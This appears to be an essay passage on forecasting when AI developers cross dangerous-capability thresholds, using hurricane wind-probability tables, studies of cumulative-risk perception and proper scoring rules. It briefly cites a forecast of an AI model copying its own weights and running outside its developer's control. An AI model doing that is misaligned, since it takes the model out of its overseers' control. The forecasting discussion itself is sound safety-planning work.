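Broadwater uses the results of the repeated-prompt tests for a simpler forecast:

expected failures = number of uses × failure rate

On 90 prompts, GPT-OSS-20B's rate implied 1,262 harmful outputs per 100,000 uses, and Gemma 3N's implied 5,361. When Broadwater also counted answers to prompts the models should have refused, the figures were 1,715 and 19,504. This broader definition of failure raised the ratio between the two models' rates from about 4 to about 11.

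Broadwater calls the formula a first approximation that assumes independent uses and does not model adaptive or adversarial behaviour. Correlation between uses does not by itself change the expected number, as long as the average rate in deployment matches the average rate in the test.

The formula is most useful for failures common enough to observe in the smaller stage. If no failures are observed there, the measured rate is zero, and the formula predicts zero failures for any number of later uses. In the example with 1,000 test queries, sampling one answer to each would have had only about a 0.1% chance of producing a harmful one. The formula would then almost certainly predict no harmful answers in 100,000 uses, although the elicitation probabilities imply a 12% chance of at least one.

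### Why these forecasts do not predict a capability crossing

All these methods forecast how often a model will do something as it is used more. They assume that the model, its tools, its computing budget and its safeguards stay the same, so they leave out the changes most likely to make the system cross a threshold during a rollout.

A low frequency can also mean that the model lacks the ability, or that it has the ability and nearly always refuses. Kaur notes that if a capable model would rarely show the behaviour in a test, a clean result is almost as likely from a capable model as from an incapable one, however many prompts the testers use. Before Company A looks at the results of the tester stage, the chance that the model has crossed the threshold by the end of that stage is 10.5%. If only one capable model in ten would produce an attack during the stage, a clean record lowers the chance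 only to 9.6%.

The opposite mistake is to treat one success among many uses as a crossing. Company A's definition requires at least 10 successes in 20 attempts at a fixed task. A model that succeeds 1% of the time would succeed 10 times in 1,000 attempts on average, but its chance of succeeding at least 10 times in 20 is less than 1 in 100 trillion.

The forecasts come closest to predicting a crossing when the threshold is "ever succeeds" within a stated number of attempts. The developer can then switch off the safeguards, estimate the chance of success for each way of attempting the task, and forecast the chance of at least one success. The developer would still need to estimate separately how likely new tools, more computing or better methods are to raise those chances during the stage.

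## Presenting both figures so that readers do not confuse them

Most readers of Company A's forecast will not have followed the calculation. If they see only "22%" for the third quarter, some will take it as the chance that the company has crossed the threshold by the end of September, which is about 50%. The US National Hurricane Center has published the same two kinds of figure in its wind forecasts for many years, and it prints them side by side to prevent this confusion.

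### The hurricane table

With each forecast for a tropical storm or hurricane, the National Hurricane Center lists towns in the area and gives the chance that sustained winds there will reach 39, 58 or 74 miles per hour. The figures below are from one of its forecasts for Buras, Louisiana, during Tropical Storm Isaac in 2012. An X means less than 1%.

| Hours after the forecast | 39 mph or more (%) | 58 mph or more (%) | 74 mph or more (%) |
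|---|---|---|---|
| 0–12 | X | X | X |
| 12–24 | X (X) | X (X) | X (X) |
| 24–36 | 4 (4) | X (X) | X (X) |
| 36–48 | 22 (26) | 3 (3) | X (X) |
| 48–72 | 30 (56) | 21 (24) | 11 (11) |
| 72–96 | 8 (64) | 6 (30) | 4 (15) |
| 96–120 | 2 (66) | 3 (33) | 1 (16) |

The first number is the chance that winds first reach that speed during the interval. The number in brackets is the chance that they reach it by the end of the interval. Readers can check the number in brackets by adding the first numbers up to that point, since 4 + 22 + 30 = 56.

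The National Hurricane Center's *Tropical Cyclone Wind Speed Probabilities Products* (2014) explains that the cumulative figure shows decision-makers how likely the event is to happen at all, and the other figure shows when it is most likely to start. A family in Buras would use the 66% to decide whether to leave, and the jump in the chance after 36 hours to decide when.

The National Hurricane Center has also renamed the first number. *Tropical Cyclone Wind Speed Probabilities Products (Text)* (2009) calls it an "individual period" probability, but by 2014 the center was calling it an "onset" probability. The newer name is better because it makes clear that the winds must *start* in the interval. For a capability threshold, "first crossed in" and "crossed by" make the distinction equally clear without technical terms.

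The center calculates both numbers from the same set of simulated storms, so they cannot contradict each other. It generates many plausible tracks and intensities around its official forecast and calculates the share in which each place gets the winds. If a company asks one group of experts for the chance in each quarter and another group for the chance by December, the answers may conflict, so it should calculate one set of figures from the other.

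The three columns would also suit a developer with several tiers, such as OpenAI's High and Critical. A model that meets the harder threshold also meets the easier one, so the bracketed, cumulative figure for the harder threshold can never be higher. The first figure can be. On the fifth day at Buras, the chance that winds first reach 58 mph is 3%, while the chance that they first reach 39 mph is 2%, because 39 mph winds would probably have started earlier. A reviewer checking the order of the tiers should therefore compare only the cumulative figures.

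### The figure the center leaves out

The center also defines a third kind of figure, which it calls incremental. This is the chance that the winds occur at some point during an interval, including winds that started earlier and are still blowing. The National Weather Service's *Tropical Cyclone Wind Speed Probabilities*, a page of local maps, shows all three and matches each to a question:

- Incremental: will these winds occur here during this period?
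- Onset: will they begin here during this period?
- Cumulative: will they occur here at any time in the next five days?

In 2014 the center stated, without giving a reason, that its official text and graphics did not include incremental values. They may never have included them, since the National Weather Service's *Changes to Tropical Cyclone Probabilistic Wind Speed Products* (2007) announced only that the center would be *able* to issue incremental forecasts from 15 May of that year. By definition, a storm that blows across two intervals counts in both, so one drawback of incremental values is that they can add up to more than the cumulative probability.

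An incremental figure would add nothing for Company A's threshold. Once the company crosses the threshold, it stays past it, so the chance that it is past the threshold at some point in the third quarter is the 50%. But harmful incidents can happen repeatedly, so the chance of *an* incident in the third quarter may be much higher than the chance that the *first* incident happens then. Anyone reporting on incidents has to specify which probability they mean.

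The National Weather Service also warns that an onset probability near zero does not mean the winds are unlikely, because they may already have started. Readers could misread the 10% for Company A's fourth quarter in the same way.

### Company A's year in the same form

The table below gives the four-quarter figures calculated earlier, rounded to whole percentages.

| | January–March | April–June | July–September | October–December | Not in 2027 |
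|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First crossed in the quarter (crossed by its end), % | 10 (10) | 18 (28) | 22 (50) | 10 (60) | 40 |

The last column is an addition to the hurricane format. Without it, readers would have to calculate the 40% chance of no crossing all year.

People will quote a figure without the table, so the company should supply a sentence for them to copy:

> As of 1 January 2027, Company A estimates a 22% chance that one of its models first crosses the threshold between 1 July and 30 September 2027, and a 50% chance that one has crossed it by 30 September, a figure that includes the 22%.

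The words "first", "between" and "by" distinguish the two figures, and the last sentence keeps readers from adding them together. Without "first", "a 22% chance in the third quarter" could also describe a hazard. If only one number fits, as in a headline, the company should give the cumulative probability for the date that matters to the decision, which is 60% if the new safeguards are due on 31 December.

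The hazard belongs in a separate sentence that starts with "if": "If no model has crossed the threshold by 30 June, the chance that one will cross it in the next three months is 30%." Putting 22%, 50% and 30% in one sentence about one quarter would confuse most readers.

The company should also avoid overemphasizing the most likely quarter. The day before Hurricane Charley struck Florida in 2004, the center's forecast track passed over Tampa. The chance of hurricane-force winds was about 30% both at Tampa and at Port Charlotte, where the storm came ashore. Someone who looked only at the track could have thought Port Charlotte was safe. Similarly, Company A's probability for the third quarter is only four percentage points higher than for the second, so writing "we expect the crossing in the third quarter" would hide how close they are.

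### A version for stages

The same layout works for the six-month rollout. The first row gives the probability if Company A carries out its whole plan. The second row accounts for a 30% chance that, after a clean tester stage, the company withdraws the model instead of releasing it.

| Figures in % | Internal use (1 month) | Selected testers (2 months) | General release (3 months) | No crossing |
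|---|---|---|---|---|
| If the company completes the rollout | 3 (3) | 8 (11) | 12 (22) | 78 |
| Allowing for a halt after the testers | 3 (3) | 8 (11) | 8 (19) | 81 |

In the first row, 11 and 12 add up to 23, but the table shows 22 because the figures are rounded from 10.5, 11.9 and 22.4. A note under the table should explain this, or readers who check the sums will suspect a mistake. More decimal places would not help much, since forecasters rarely know such probabilities to within a percentage point.

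Each heading gives the length of the stage because a longer stage allows more time for a crossing, which raises its probability. Per month, general release and the tester stage are almost equally risky, at 4.0% and 3.8%, even though the total for general release is about 50% higher. The intervals in the hurricane table also differ in length. At Buras, the largest onset probability is 30%, for hours 48 to 72, but that interval is twice as long as the previous one, which has 22%. If the 30% is spread evenly, each half has 15%, so the most likely twelve-hour period for onset is hours 36 to 48.

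The sentence for general release would be: "If Company A completes the rollout as planned, there is a 12% chance that the model first crosses the threshold during the three months of general release, and a 22% chance that it will have crossed by the end of that period." Without the opening condition, the reader cannot tell which row the figures come from. A company that expects a stage to end on a particular date should also give that date and say which figure it will keep if the date slips.

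### How people judge repeated risks

If a company published only the chance for each period, readers would have to combine the chances themselves, and research on other risks suggests that most would get this wrong.

A house with a 1% chance of flooding each year has a 26% chance of flooding at least once over a 30-year mortgage (1 − 0.99^30), if the years are independent. Few people calculate such risks correctly. *Understanding cumulative risk* (McCloy, Byrne and Johnson-Laird, 2009) reviews the evidence and gives the example of a drug with a 5% yearly risk of a harmful side effect. The chance of getting through five years without harm is 0.95^5, or 77%. In one study, only one or two people in a hundred answered such a question correctly.

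Some people misjudge even whether a probability rises or falls over time. Shaklee and Fischhoff (1990), in *The Psychology of Contraceptive Surprises*, asked people about the chance of avoiding pregnancy with different contraceptives over time. According to McCloy and colleagues, only half realised that this chance keeps falling the longer a couple relies on the method. The others thought it stayed the same, rose, or went up and down. Many of those who knew it falls underestimated how fast.

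Other people make the opposite error. In four studies published in 1997, the psychologist Doyle asked about contraceptives and natural disasters over periods from one month to 50 years. No one in these studies used the correct method to estimate the chance of at least one event, and the most popular method was to multiply the yearly chance by the number of years. In one question, a house had a 0.5% chance of damage each year. Multiplying gives 25% over 50 years, when the correct answer is 22%. The error is much greater with larger yearly chances, and the method led some people to probabilities above 100%. Adding Company A's hazards to get 80% for the year is the same mistake.

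The errors do not cancel out. *Understanding Cumulative Risk Perception from Judgments and Choices* (De La Maza, Davis and colleagues, 2019) found that one group of participants severely underestimated the cumulative chance of a flood, while another moderately overestimated it. An average over all participants would have hidden this difference. The study was an online survey that randomly assigned people to either judge the risk first or make insurance decisions first (De La Maza, Azevedo and colleagues, *Cumulative risk judgments and choice*). The people who underestimated the risk also made riskier choices. Giving people the cumulative figure directly takes almost no extra effort, and it improved both their judgments and their choices.

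In *Accident Probabilities and Seat Belt Usage*, Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein tested whether the cumulative figure changes what people intend to do. They calculated that about 1 car trip in 3.5 million ended in a death and 1 in 100,000 in a disabling injury. Over 50 years of driving, or about 40,000 trips, a person has roughly a 1% chance of death and a 33% chance of at least one disabling injury.

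One study randomly assigned 79 people, most of them students, to two groups. The first group saw the figures for a single trip, and the second saw those for 40,000 trips.

| Response | Single-trip figures | Lifetime figures |
|---|---|---|
| Expected their seat belt use to change (single-trip group) or increase (lifetime group) | 10% | 39% |
| Favoured a law requiring seat belts or air bags | 54% | 78% |

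Later, both groups saw both sets of figures, and 80% found the lifetime argument more convincing. But the single-trip group had also read that seat belts were "just not necessary", and the lifetime group had read that they were "quite important", so these statements may explain some of the difference. The researchers measured what people expected to do, and warned that the effect might fade after many safe trips.

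These studies support printing the cumulative figure, but they tested risks that repeat at a constant rate. Company A's hazards change every quarter, and McCloy and colleagues think changing risks are even harder for people to combine. There is less evidence about whether a second number in brackets stops people from confusing the two, so a developer should try its table on a few readers before publishing it. It could ask them for the chance that the company has crossed the threshold by 30 September and see whether they answer 50%.

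In McCloy and colleagues' experiments, people did better when the wording helped them focus on the relevant group of cases. Using counts, such as 80 people out of 100, instead of percentages made no reliable difference. So if readers confuse the two figures, replacing "50%" with "50 out of 100" probably won't help much on its own. It may help more to spell out the groups: "Of 100 possible versions of 2027, 28 have a crossing by the end of June, another 22 have one between July and September, and 50 have none by then."

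Slovic and colleagues calculated the seat belt figures by treating every trip as independent and equally risky, an assumption that readers could easily miss. If some drivers are much more dangerous than others, the average person's chance of at least one injury is below 33%, for the same reason that a shared uncertain rate makes a clean record more likely. Anyone who publishes a cumulative figure calculated from a per-use rate should therefore state their assumptions about correlation.

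A company can also make the risk look large or small by its choice of period. The same 1% yearly flood risk is 5% over five years and 87% over 200. The 200-year figure is correct but useless to someone with a 30-year mortgage. A developer should choose a period that suits the decision being made, such as the time until its safeguards will be ready, and keep to it in later reports even if the number becomes uncomfortable.

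### Words instead of numbers

Companies often make forecasts without giving a probability. In a post about its March 2025 recommendations to the US government, Anthropic wrote that "we expect powerful AI systems will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027". By powerful AI it meant systems that match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most fields. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* tries to work out what probability Anthropic meant by "expect".

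"We expect" sounds like a chance of more than 50%, but the recommendations themselves stated that such systems "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027". The essay Anthropic cited, by its chief executive Dario Amodei, also used "could". Redwood Research suggests that such words might mean only a substantial chance, perhaps above 25%, but it used 50% as a working assumption. The Redwood author's own estimate in late 2025 was about 6%.

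Adding a percentage to the prediction of powerful AI "in late 2026 or early 2027" would not have shown whether the percentage covered only that period or any time up to early 2027. Redwood Research reads the prediction as powerful AI *by* early 2027. It reasons that anyone who gives this better than even odds must also give more than about 25% to the period before October 2026. If the figures were exactly 50% and 25%, the chance of a first arrival in late 2026 or early 2027 would be 25%, so the same phrase could stand for either 25% or 50%.

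The dates were vague as well. Redwood Research reads "early 2027" as the first third of the year but allows that it could mean the first half. It also could not tell whether OpenAI's date of March 2028 for an automated AI researcher was a forecast or a target. Pachocki had called such dates "internal goals" and added that the company might be quite wrong about them. A company may set a target that it has only a 20% chance of meeting, so a report should present targets and forecasts separately.

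Numbers can also mislead readers when different kinds appear together. AI Digest's *Timeline of AI forecasts* (2026) arranges 125 predictions from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold by date. According to its introduction, forecasters predicted when each statement would come true or, for some, the chance that it would come true by a given date. An event's position on the timeline can therefore be a median date or the deadline in a question. One entry for March 2027 is an AI model copying its own weights and running outside its developer's control. Someone who skims the timeline could think that forecasters expect this in March, but the label beside it gives a 16% chance by then, which means they think it probably won't happen by that date.

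The timeline gives a 27% chance of artificial general intelligence (AGI) before 2028, 49% before 2030, 57% before 2031 and 68% before 2035. Subtracting each figure from the next gives the chance that AGI first arrives between those two dates, which is the form the hurricane center uses.

| | Before 2028 | 2028–2029 | 2030 | 2031–2034 | Not before 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI first achieved in the period (by its end), % | 27 (27) | 22 (49) | 8 (57) | 11 (68) | 32 |

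The chance of a first arrival during 2030 is 8%, while the 57% in the timeline is the chance of arrival by the 2030 deadline. Such differences between cumulative figures are approximate, because different people may have answered each question and the definitions may differ. Another entry gives a 23% chance of AGI that achieves "human-level cognitive tasks" by December 2028, which is lower than the 27% given for AGI by December 2027. The cumulative probability of a single event can't fall, so either the two entries describe different events or the forecasts conflict. A company that publishes several figures should print the definition next to each one or use one definition for all of them.

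### Small percentages and ranges

The hurricane center repeatedly warns that a probability that looks small may still matter. It asks people to consider the consequences of not preparing for an extreme event, even if the chance at their location is only 5% or 10%.

This can be turned into a rule. Preparing is worthwhile when

probability > cost of preparing / loss that preparing would avoid

If early safeguards cost Company A $2 million and would avoid a loss of $40 million, they are worth buying at any probability above 5%. The chance of a crossing in the first quarter alone is 10%. Printing the break-even probability beside the forecast lets readers compare the two instead of judging whether 10% sounds high.

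The level that deserves attention can also depend on how far ahead the forecast is. The National Weather Service lists critical levels for its incremental values, based on past forecasts. For tropical-storm winds, the level falls from 45% in the first 12-hour period to 10% in the tenth. For hurricane winds, it falls from 25% to 4%. Storm forecasts are less certain further ahead, so even places that are later hit rarely get a high figure five days in advance. A developer with a long enough forecasting record could set similar levels for its own forecasts. Few developers have one yet, so the cost rule is more practical for now.

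One company can also be unlikely to cross a threshold even when at least one company in the industry is likely to. Before Hurricane Katrina in 2005, the chance of hurricane-force winds within five days was below 25% at every point along the northern Gulf coast, but some part of that coast was nearly certain to be hit. If ten developers each had an independent 15% chance of crossing a threshold this year, the chance that at least one did would be 80%. The report should therefore name the company in the same sentence as the number.

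Company A should also give a range, since its hazards are uncertain. One way is to recalculate the chance of a crossing by 31 December with every hazard halved and then with every hazard raised by half. This gives a range of 35% to 77%, compared with 60% in the main forecast.

A range works better for the cumulative figures than for the period probabilities. The chance of a first crossing in the fourth quarter is 7.3% with the low hazards and 9.8% with the high ones, but 10.1% in the main forecast, which is higher than both. High hazards make a crossing in the fourth quarter more likely if none has happened before, but they also make an earlier crossing more likely. A reader who saw "10%, range 7% to 10%" would wrongly conclude that the fourth-quarter hazard is known almost exactly.

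The company should also explain how it got the range. This range shows how much the answer depends on the hazards, but a reader might mistake it for an interval with a 90% chance of containing the right answer.

### A one-page report

The template below is filled in with Company A's example. For a rollout, the company would replace the quarters with stages and give each stage's length and the chance that it goes ahead. The full definition, with the test conditions and the rules for handling cheating, can go in an appendix.

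| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| **Date of issue** | 1 January 2027 |
| **Definition** | Company A's first determination that one of its models, released or not, can complete a fixed 32-step simulated cyberattack in at least 10 of 20 attempts, with safeguards off. The crossing date is the day the passing test ends. |
| **Status** | No Company A model had passed the test before 1 January 2027. |
| **Main figure** | 60% chance of a crossing by 31 December 2027, when new safeguards are due |
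| **First crossed in the quarter (crossed by its end)** | January–March: 10% (10%)<br>April–June: 18% (28%)<br>July–September: 22% (50%)<br>October–December: 10% (60%) |
| **Chance of no crossing in 2027** | 40% |
| **Hazard** | 10%, 20%, 30% and 20% for the four quarters. Each applies only if no crossing has happened before that quarter starts. |
| **Range** | 35% to 77% by 31 December. The low figure halves every hazard and the high figure raises every hazard by half. |
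| **Assumptions on rollout** | Company A finishes its large training run in the summer and does not pause training or testing. The figures cover every stage, including internal use. |
| **Assumptions on correlation** | All copies of a model have the same ability, so more uses do not add separate chances of a crossing. The third and fourth quarters both depend on the same training run. |
| **Not covered** | Crossings that the tests miss, crossings by other companies, and the chance of an attack or other harm |
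| **Next revision** | 15 April 2027, after the safety committee's deadline for ruling on the March test, or earlier if a model passes the test or the training schedule changes |

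## Revising and scoring the figures as stages pass

Suppose the first quarter of 2027 ends and none of Company A's models has passed the test. The chance of a crossing by 31 December has fallen from 59.7% in January to 55.2%, although the forecaster has not changed the hazard for any quarter. A forecast can change because time passes without a crossing, because new evidence arrives, or because someone changes the definition. Readers who see only the old and new figures can't tell these causes apart, so the company should report the effect of each separately.

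### A quarter without a crossing

Of the 10,000 possible versions of 2027, 9,000 have no crossing in the first quarter. In 4,968 of those the crossing comes later in the year, which is 55.2%. In general, if period j has ended without a crossing, the cumulative probability for a later period k becomes

revised F(k) = [F(k) − F(j)] / [1 − F(j)]

| Forecast made | April–June | July–September | October–December | By 31 December |
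|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 January | 18% | 21.6% | 10.1% | 59.7% |
| 1 April, no crossing yet | 20% | 24% | 11.2% | 55.2% |
| 1 July, no crossing yet | – | 30% | 14% | 44% |
| 1 October, no crossing yet | – | – | 20% | 20% |

The chance for each remaining quarter rises while the chance for the whole year falls. The January forecast already allowed for both changes. It gave a 10% chance that the whole-year figure would jump to 100% by April and a 90% chance that it would drop to 55.2%, and the weighted average of these is 59.7%. A good forecaster should therefore expect a series of small reductions in most years, and such reductions don't show that the first figure was too high.

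A quarter without a crossing can also be evidence that the hazard is lower than people thought. If the company built its curve by averaging Ana's and Ben's forecasts, the formula already accounts for this, since the hazard of the averaged curve falls each quarter. The chance for the year drops from 64.1% to 48.7% after a first quarter without a crossing. A forecaster who then cut the hazard again because nothing happened would count the same quarter twice.

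The formula also applies to stages. In the six-month rollout, the chance of a crossing by the end of general release starts at 22.4%. It falls to 20.1% if internal use ends without a crossing, and to 13.3% if the tester stage does too, or 15.3% allowing for crossings that the tests miss.

### How far the median date should move

If the hazard is constant, each month without a crossing makes the median crossing date one month later. At 20% a quarter, for example, the median is always 9.3 months away. The median date moves by less than the time that has passed if the hazard is rising, and by more if it is falling. Company A's median moves from 4 October to about 19 November after the first 90-day quarter passes without a crossing, a delay of only 46 days, because its riskiest quarter is still to come.

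Readers can try this out on Metaculus' public forecasting question *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020). The table gives the dates by which its forecasters think there is a 25%, 50% and 75% chance that such a system will have been devised.

| Date of forecast | 25% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 August 2025 | 9 January 2026 | 19 April 2027 | 5 June 2030 |
| 20 June 2026 | 11 November 2026 | 23 June 2028 | March 2032 |
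| 26 October 2026 | 23 September 2026 | 3 September 2027 | 1 November 2029 |

Between August 2025 and June 2026, the median date moved 14 months later, although less than 10 months passed. If the hazard was constant or rising, the time that passed without a crossing could explain at most 10 months of that shift.

But the August curve had a steeply falling hazard. It reached 25% within about four months and took another 15 months to reach 50%. By 20 June, roughly a third of its probability was on dates that had already passed. Removing that third moves the median to around spring 2029, about two years later than April 2027. Metaculus's June median was therefore earlier than the passage of time alone would have made it, and forecasters had probably also come to expect faster progress. This is only a rough check, since some people never update their forecasts and a crowd's curve need not behave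 like one careful person's.

Metaculus's October median was more than nine months earlier than its June median. The passage of time alone cannot make a median earlier, so the evidence, the forecasters or their reading of the question must have changed. In October, the 25% date was already a month in the past. Either many forecasts were out of date, or some forecasters thought that a system had already qualified and nobody had confirmed it. If no system had qualified, removing the probability on past dates would put the median in autumn 2028, about a year later than the published one. Company A should check its own forecast for probability on past dates each time it reissues the table.

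When the hazard falls over time, a period that passes without a crossing can move the median date years later. AI Digest's June figures, for example, gave a 27% chance of AGI before 2028 and a 49% chance before 2030. If 2027 ends without AGI and nobody learns anything else, the chance of AGI before 2030 drops to 30%, and the median moves from early 2030 to about 2033.

### New evidence

A forecaster revises a forecast for new evidence by multiplying the odds of a crossing by a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely the evidence is if a crossing is coming than if it isn't. Suppose Company A's best checkpoint succeeds in 6 of 20 attempts in its March test, and the forecaster thinks this result is twice as likely if a crossing follows by December as if none does. The odds then double from 1.23 to 2.46, and the chance rises from 55.2% to 71.1%.

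METR's November 2026 report on Anthropic led to a much larger revision. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) inferred from it that AI was speeding up Anthropic's progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their forecasting model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. They now all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. The term means, roughly, AI good enough that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the best human researchers without AI. Kokotajlo, whose forecast was the earliest, had previously given even odds of this happening before 2029.

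One of their methods was to keep the old model but discard every simulated future in which the speed-up had not reached 1.7 by November. The median date among the remaining futures was February 2027. The median moved later when they also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May, because growth from 1.2 to 1.7 in six months is slower than in a typical remaining future. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. I would put more weight on the simpler ones, since filtering relies on the model in the kind of future to which it had assigned a very low probability.

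Anthropic redacted much of the evidence in METR's report, and Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes a sceptic who thought the report "is missing too much". Zvi, in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50% and argues that many people should have revised their estimates months earlier. A company that changes its forecast because of a report like METR's should name the report beside the change. If METR later corrects its estimate, the company can undo that change without affecting its other revisions.

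### A changed definition

In April 2026, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* moved Kokotajlo's median for an "Automated Coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An AI reaches this milestone when a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software. The wording of the milestone stayed the same, but Kokotajlo lowered the 80% time horizon he thought it would require from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. He also shortened his estimate of the horizon's current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and the project switched to a newer version of METR's measurements.

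A rough calculation can separate the two main changes. The best 80% horizon at the time was 1.5 hours. If a year means 2,000 working hours, a three-year horizon is 12 doublings away and a one-year horizon is 10.4.

| Required horizon | Doubling every 5.5 months | Doubling every 4 months |
|---|---|---|
| Three years | 66 months | 48 months |
| One year | 57 months | 42 months |

Together the changes bring the date forward by 24 months. The lower requirement accounts for 9 of those months if it is applied first and 6 if it is applied second, so the company should always apply the changes in the same order and state that order. These figures differ from the project's own because the project's model lets progress accelerate.

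A new method can have an even larger effect. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full coding automation three to five years later than the model it replaced, largely because it assumed that AI would speed up research less before that point. By August 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* acknowledged that it was unclear which time horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one does. It added two other ways to set the requirement, one based on how much AI speeds up software engineers and the other on revenue.

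Company A can avoid most of the confusion by calculating the forecast under both definitions on the day it changes one. Suppose it lowers the pass mark from 10 successes in 20 attempts to 8. Its record for the spring might read:

| Cause | Chance of a crossing by 31 December | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast of 1 January | 59.7% | – |
| First quarter passed without a crossing | 55.2% | −4.5 |
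| Six successes in the March test | 71.1% | +15.9 |
| Pass mark lowered to 8 | 76% | +4.9 |

The company should still score its January forecast against the original pass mark. Otherwise it could rescue a bad forecast by moving the threshold.

### The logarithmic score

The logarithmic rule scores a forecast by the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. The best possible score is zero, which a forecast gets if it gave the actual outcome a probability of 1. If Company A crosses in the third quarter, its January forecast scores ln 0.216, or −1.53. If the year ends without a crossing, the forecast scores ln 0.403, or −0.91.

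*A Proper Scoring Rule for Validation of Competing Risks Models* (2021) explains that a strictly proper rule like this one encourages honesty, because forecasters get their best expected score only by reporting what they believe. A forecaster who believes a crossing has a 60% chance expects to score 0.6 × ln 0.6 + 0.4 × ln 0.4, or −0.67, by reporting 60%, and −0.98 by reporting 90%.

A score means little without another to compare it with. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* points out that a perfect record on whether the sun will rise is unimpressive. The table compares the scores of Company A, Ana, Ben, and someone who knows nothing and gives 20% to each of the five outcomes.

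| Outcome | Company A | Ana | Ben | 20% each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crossing in January–March | −2.30 | −0.69 | −2.30 | −1.61 |
| Crossing in April–June | −1.71 | −1.39 | −2.41 | −1.61 |
| Crossing in July–September | −1.53 | −2.08 | −2.51 | −1.61 |
| Crossing in October–December | −2.29 | −2.77 | −2.62 | −1.61 |
| No crossing in 2027 | −0.91 | −2.77 | −0.42 | −1.61 |

Company A would barely beat the know-nothing forecast if the crossing came in the third quarter, the one it thought most likely.

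The score also splits into one term per period. Company A gave a 21.6% chance to the third quarter because it expected to get through two quarters without a crossing and then have one, so

ln 0.216 = ln 0.9 + ln 0.8 + ln 0.3 = −0.11 − 0.22 − 1.20

For a year without a crossing, the terms are ln 0.9, ln 0.8, ln 0.7 and ln 0.8. The company can therefore score each hazard as soon as its quarter ends, without waiting for a crossing. If it revises its hazards, it should keep two totals, one for the January forecast and one for the hazards in force when each quarter began. A forecaster who raises the third-quarter hazard to 45% in June deserves credit for the revision only in the second total.

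*Countdown Regression* (2018) notes that the logarithmic rule harshly penalises forecasts that are confident and wrong. A forecaster who gives 0% to something that then happens scores minus infinity, and no later success can make up for it. The rule also gives no credit for near misses. Suppose the crossing comes in the third quarter, and two forecasters had each given that quarter 20% and "not in 2027" another 20%. One had put the remaining 60% on the second quarter and the other on the first. Both score −1.61, although the forecaster who favoured the second quarter was closer.

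An alternative, the continuous ranked probability score, rewards forecasts for being close. For quarterly forecasts, a forecaster can approximate it by taking the cumulative probability at the end of each quarter and subtracting 1 if the crossing has happened by then. The score is the sum of the squares of these results, and lower is better. The forecaster who favoured the second quarter gets 0.44 and the one who favoured the first gets 0.80. For a company that has to finish its safeguards in time, being one quarter out is much less serious than being two out, so both scores are worth publishing.

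### Crossings that nobody can date exactly

If the forecast concerns the ability itself, the company may know only that the crossing came between a failed test and a passed one. *Countdown Regression* gives the proper treatment, which is to score the probability that the forecast put on the whole interval:

score = ln [F(first passed test) − F(last failed test)]

Suppose Company A fails a test on 31 March, skips the June test and passes on 30 September. The January forecast gave a 39.6% probability to a crossing in those six months, so it scores −0.93. This is better than the −1.53 it would have scored for a crossing in the third quarter alone, but only because a longer interval is easier to hit. Scores are comparable only between forecasters judged on the same interval.

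Sometimes there is no failed test to start from. According to Zvi, Cotra, who works at METR, wrote after reading its report that Anthropic's "dramatic acceleration" threshold seemed to have been crossed already. If Anthropic confirmed this without saying when the crossing happened, a forecast could be scored only by ln F, where F is the probability it gave to a crossing by the date of the confirmation.

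If the year ends without a crossing, the forecaster scores the probability of reaching the cut-off without one, following *Proper Scoring Rules for Right-Censored Survival Data* (2026). This gives the ln 0.403. The method is fair if the company fixed the cut-off in advance. *Theory and Applications of Proper Scoring Rules* (2014) likewise guarantees honest scoring of hazards only if the reason for stopping carries no information about when the event would have come. If Company A stopped testing in July because a checkpoint looked alarmingly close to the threshold, scoring the year as "no crossing by 30 June" would reward whoever had given the lowest hazards, even though a crossing was near. The forecast should include cancellation of the model as a separate outcome. In the earlier example, a cancellation in the third quarter had a 5.6% chance and would score ln 0.056, or −2.88.

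### What one crossing can prove

A forecaster is well calibrated if the things they give a 20% chance happen about 20% of the time. One crossing can't show whether a forecaster is well calibrated, because it is compatible with any forecast above zero. If Company A crosses in 2027, a forecaster who gave that a 90% chance did better than one who gave it 60%, but the result is only 1.5 times as likely under the first forecast as under the second.

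A forecaster needs about 60 independent forecasts of 20% to estimate how often such events actually happen to within 10 percentage points, at 95% confidence. At one forecast per quarter, that takes 15 years. Forecasting smaller questions builds a record sooner. *hurtling through 2026* (2026) makes ten predictions about what AI will do by the end of the year, two in each of five areas, including game play, video and maths. In each area, it gives one task a chance of about 80% and a harder one about 20%. The author gave all ten interim grades in August. This is still a small sample. If the predictions were independent, a perfectly calibrated forecaster would see three or fewer of the five 80% predictions come true about a quarter of the time.

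Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, also graded early predictions before the main event. They estimated that measured progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and later data raised this to about 75%. A check like this can show whether a forecast is running fast or slow, which could help a company adjust its hazards, but it can't test whether the stated probabilities were right. The estimate also depends on the averaging method, since averaging over individual predictions instead of categories had already given 75% in February.

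### Several developers, one test

Forecasting the same threshold at ten companies provides less evidence than ten independent tests would. The companies use similar methods and chips and copy each other's advances, so their crossings tend to come together. Suppose a forecaster gives each company a 20% chance of crossing this year, and six cross. If the crossings were independent, the chance of six or more would be only 0.6%, and the forecast would look badly wrong. If the crossings have a correlation of 0.5 and the shared rate follows a beta distribution, the chance is 16%, and the result is unremarkable. By the formula for effective sample size, the ten companies count as only 1.8 independent tests at that correlation.

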